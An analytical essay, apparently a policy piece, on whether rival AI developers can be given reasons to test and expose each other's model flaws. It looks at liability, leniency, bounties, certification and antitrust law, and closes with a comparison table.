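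Even if the developer was warned, an injured person usually still has to show that it owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the injury. A warning that the model leaks passwords would do little to help someone injured by following the model's medical advice. The developer could argue that it investigated the warning and had good reason to reject it. This will sometimes be true, because many accusations are wrong. Negligence law also gives limited help to people who have lost only money, and contracts with business customers often cap what the developer owes.

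If a criminal uses the model to hurt someone, the developer can argue that the criminal was responsible. A rival's warning about that kind of misuse would weaken this argument, because the crime would be easier to foresee.

Musk's claim is most plausible when a company has ignored clear evidence of a serious danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto, which the trial judge had reduced from the jury's award of $125 million. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable, and Ford could have improved it cheaply. An AI developer's internal tests could be just as damaging in court, so a rival's warning matters most when the developer didn't already know about the danger.

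That gives developers a reason to avoid warnings. Ehsan argues that the first company to accept cross-testing acquires a paper trail that its competitors avoid. Suppose the flaw above has a 5% chance of causing harm of 400, and that injured people would win 20% of cases if the developer had not been warned and 80% if it had. A developer that leaves the flaw in place then expects to pay 4 in legal costs without a warning and 16 with one. A warned developer will therefore pay 12 for the fix. A developer that refuses testing will leave the flaw and expect to pay 4, so refusing saves it 8 whenever its model has the flaw.

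Patent law has had a similar problem. American courts can triple the damages if a company knowingly infringes a patent. *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (Lemley and Tangri, 2003) describes how this rule discourages companies from reading other people's patents. Having read a patent could hurt a company in court, even if the knowledge helped its engineers.

Courts could treat a developer's refusal of a reasonable test as evidence of carelessness. In the example, if this raised the injured person's chance of winning to 60%, the expected legal cost of leaving the flaw would be 12, and refusing would no longer save anything. Requiring every developer to accept tests is another option, and Ehsan thinks it would remove the disadvantage of going first. Protecting a developer from lawsuits if it fixes a flaw quickly wouldn't be enough by itself, because the developer would still have to pay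 12 for the fix, compared with 4 for staying ignorant.

Liability also doesn't reward the rival for finding flaws. It gives the tested developer more reason to fix them, but as with the fine in the inspection game, a rival that cares only about profit would then test less. A law could instead punish developers that know about a dangerous flaw in a rival's model and say nothing, though American law doesn't generally require a company to warn strangers about someone else's product. In the five-developer example, a developer that knew about a flaw would do better to publish it than to stay silent if the expected penalty were above 3.75. But developers could escape the penalty by not testing, so the law would also have to require testing.

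### Rewarding the first to confess

Leniency, which spared Daimler a fine in the emissions case, is meant to break up cartels by making each member fear that another will confess first.

Suppose two developers have illegally agreed not to expose each other. Keeping the agreement is worth 20 to each, but an investigator has a 10% chance of finding it and fining each of them 60. If both stay loyal, each expects 20 − 6 = 14. Without leniency, a developer that reported the agreement would be fined 60, so neither would report it. With leniency, the first developer to report gets 0 and the other pays 60, so each also has to consider the risk that the other will report. Staying loyal is better only if the chance of that is below about 19%, where the expected gain of 14 × 0.81 roughly equals the expected loss of 60 × 0.19.

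Nathan Miller tried to measure the effect of leniency in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). In 1993, the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first company that reported a cartel before an investigation started. Miller studied 20 years of cartel prosecutions from before and after the change. The number of cartels the department discovered rose soon afterwards and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Using a model, Miller estimated that leniency reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%.

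These estimates depend on the model, since nobody can count cartels the department never found. The later fall could also have had other causes. But the pattern makes it harder to argue that the department was simply getting better at finding cartels, because discoveries would then probably have stayed high.

Leniency already applies if developers make an illegal agreement to keep quiet about each other's flaws. But such agreements are probably not the most common reason for their silence.

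A broader version might help with flaws that several models share. A developer that finds a jailbreak that works on both its own model and its rivals' has an obvious reason to say nothing. A regulator could promise not to penalize the first developer to report such a flaw for having it too, which would give each developer a reason to report before its rivals did. This would only work if the penalty were serious. California's transparency law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is probably too little, since Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

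### What current rules ask for

California's law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and describe how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing the most serious risks. It doesn't require them to use an evaluator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, recommended legal protection for third-party evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. The law included whistleblower protection and incident reporting but no safe harbour for third-party evaluators.

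Two other California bills would have made more use of outsiders. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection could offset the paper trail problem by rewarding developers for letting testers in, but developers might look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill gave rival developers a role in the testing.

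Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but they make no commitment to evaluate each other's models.

The White House Accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. It is voluntary, and a court couldn't enforce it. An auditor might find flaws that a developer had missed or hidden, but the accord doesn't give competitors a right to test each other's models or a reason to publish what they find.

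Government testing is also voluntary. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, signed agreements in 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI can therefore compare the main American developers' models without asking any of them to test a rival's.

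Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would go further, requiring safeguards and giving the federal government a role in testing advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI was open to that proposal and supported a separate framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Neither account mentions tests by competitors.

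Musk wanted peer review to start "immediately" and thought even six months was a long wait, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*. Legislation is unlikely to be that fast. A voluntary scheme could start sooner, but it would have no power to compel access or pay for results, and it would still have to overcome developers' commercial reasons for silence.

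### Would a testing pact be legal?

Competitors that want to test each other's models also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves ("per se"). They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

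Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) lists cross-testing among the kinds of cooperation that could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Felstead thinks most safety collaborations might well survive a legal challenge, but that uncertainty could still deter companies from attempting them. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 cross-testing to released models for this reason. This is speculation, and fear of revealing trade secrets would explain the limit equally well.

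The pact's antitrust risk depends on its terms. If two developers test each other's models, share only what the tests require, and remain free to release their own models and publish their findings, they have a good case under the rule of reason. Their case is weaker if they also exchange prices or detailed launch plans, and much weaker if the pact requires a developer to delay a model that fails a test, because a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output. Felstead calls a coordinated pause a hard case for the same reason, though he thinks it might be the most useful safety measure.

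Musk's plan is easier to defend on this point than a scheme that gives rivals a veto, because its testers could raise an alarm but the developer would still decide whether to launch.

Companies can already reduce their legal risk under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research. That research can include testing prototypes and exchanging results. The Act can also limit a successful plaintiff to its actual losses, plus any legal costs the court awards, instead of three times those losses. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers.

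Developers could also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. This would take time, but they would have an answer before exchanging any models. The department and the Federal Trade Commission once published general guidelines for cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to cause harm, but withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead would like the agencies to restore the guidelines and add a section on AI safety.

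He also suggests copying a 2015 cybersecurity law that exempts companies from antitrust claims when they share information about threats for security purposes. Congress could encourage public exposure as well as private warnings by protecting only agreements that leave each tester free to publish after a fixed period.

*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust waiver, but Amodei has asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. It also reports that the companies' interest in antitrust relief has made many people suspicious of their motives. The suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere, because an agreement that makes models safer can also make it harder for anyone else to sell them.

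### When incumbents certify each other

Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could approve each other's models and raise barriers to newcomers without making the models much safer. The accounting industry shows how such mutual approval can happen. For about 25 years, large American accounting firms reviewed each other's quality controls, and critics complained that none of the biggest had ever failed another. Arthur Andersen announced a favourable review from Deloitte in January 2002, shortly after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts Andersen had audited. Later that year, Congress created an independent body to inspect the largest firms.

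The accountants had little reason to be strict, because a critical review could provoke one in return or make investors distrust all auditors. The same pressures keep AI developers silent. The accountants also weren't racing to publish, and nobody paid them a bounty for finding problems. Appointing rivals as examiners may not be enough to make them expose each other.

Newcomers would also pay more in proportion to their size. Suppose four approved developers must test every model and each charges 5. A large developer that earns 100 per release would pay a fifth of that in fees, while a newcomer that earns 10 would pay twice what it earns. Fees based on revenue would solve this, but the approved developers could still delay a newcomer's tests or design them around features that only their own models have.

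Shutting out newcomers would also remove some of the developers most likely to expose others, since newcomers have the least to lose. A certification scheme that protected the leaders could therefore reduce exposure even if it increased the number of tests.

According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. He welcomes it as a sign of cooperation. Whether it protects the public or its founders will depend on who can join, who chooses the testers, and whether the testers can publish a failure without the founders' consent.

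The table compares the main instruments. Several would work better together, since a bounty is little use without access to rivals' models, and developers could easily avoid a duty to report by not testing unless they also had a duty to test.

| Instrument | Payoff it changes | Main way it fails | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to admit rivals' tests | Lowers the exposer's cost of testing | The tested developer shows testers a more cautious model, or the rival still loses too much to spillover | No general duty; rivals depend on ordinary accounts, downloadable weights or permission |
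| Bounty for each confirmed flaw | Raises the exposer's gain | Testers submit trivial or false findings | Developers offer bounties for their own flaws, but none is known for exposing a rival |
| One assigned tester per model | Removes duplicated costs and the gain from waiting for others | Developers go easy on each other over several rounds | No |
| Liability after a warning | Raises the cost of leaving a flaw | Developers refuse tests to avoid a paper trail | Ordinary negligence law may apply, but the effect of a rival's warning is uncertain |
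| Penalty for hiding a rival's known flaw | Raises the cost of silence | Developers avoid testing so that they have nothing to report | No general duty in American law |
| Leniency for the first to report | Makes confession cheaper than loyalty to a pact | Developers that are silent without a pact have nothing to confess | Yes, for illegal cartels |
| Antitrust protection for safety testing | Lowers the legal risk of cooperation | Developers use it to keep flaws private or shut out newcomers | Partly, through existing law on joint research |
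| Certification or outside audits | Rewards passing a test, if customers or courts give weight to the result | Developers choose lenient examiners, or incumbents control the standard | The White House Accord provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary |
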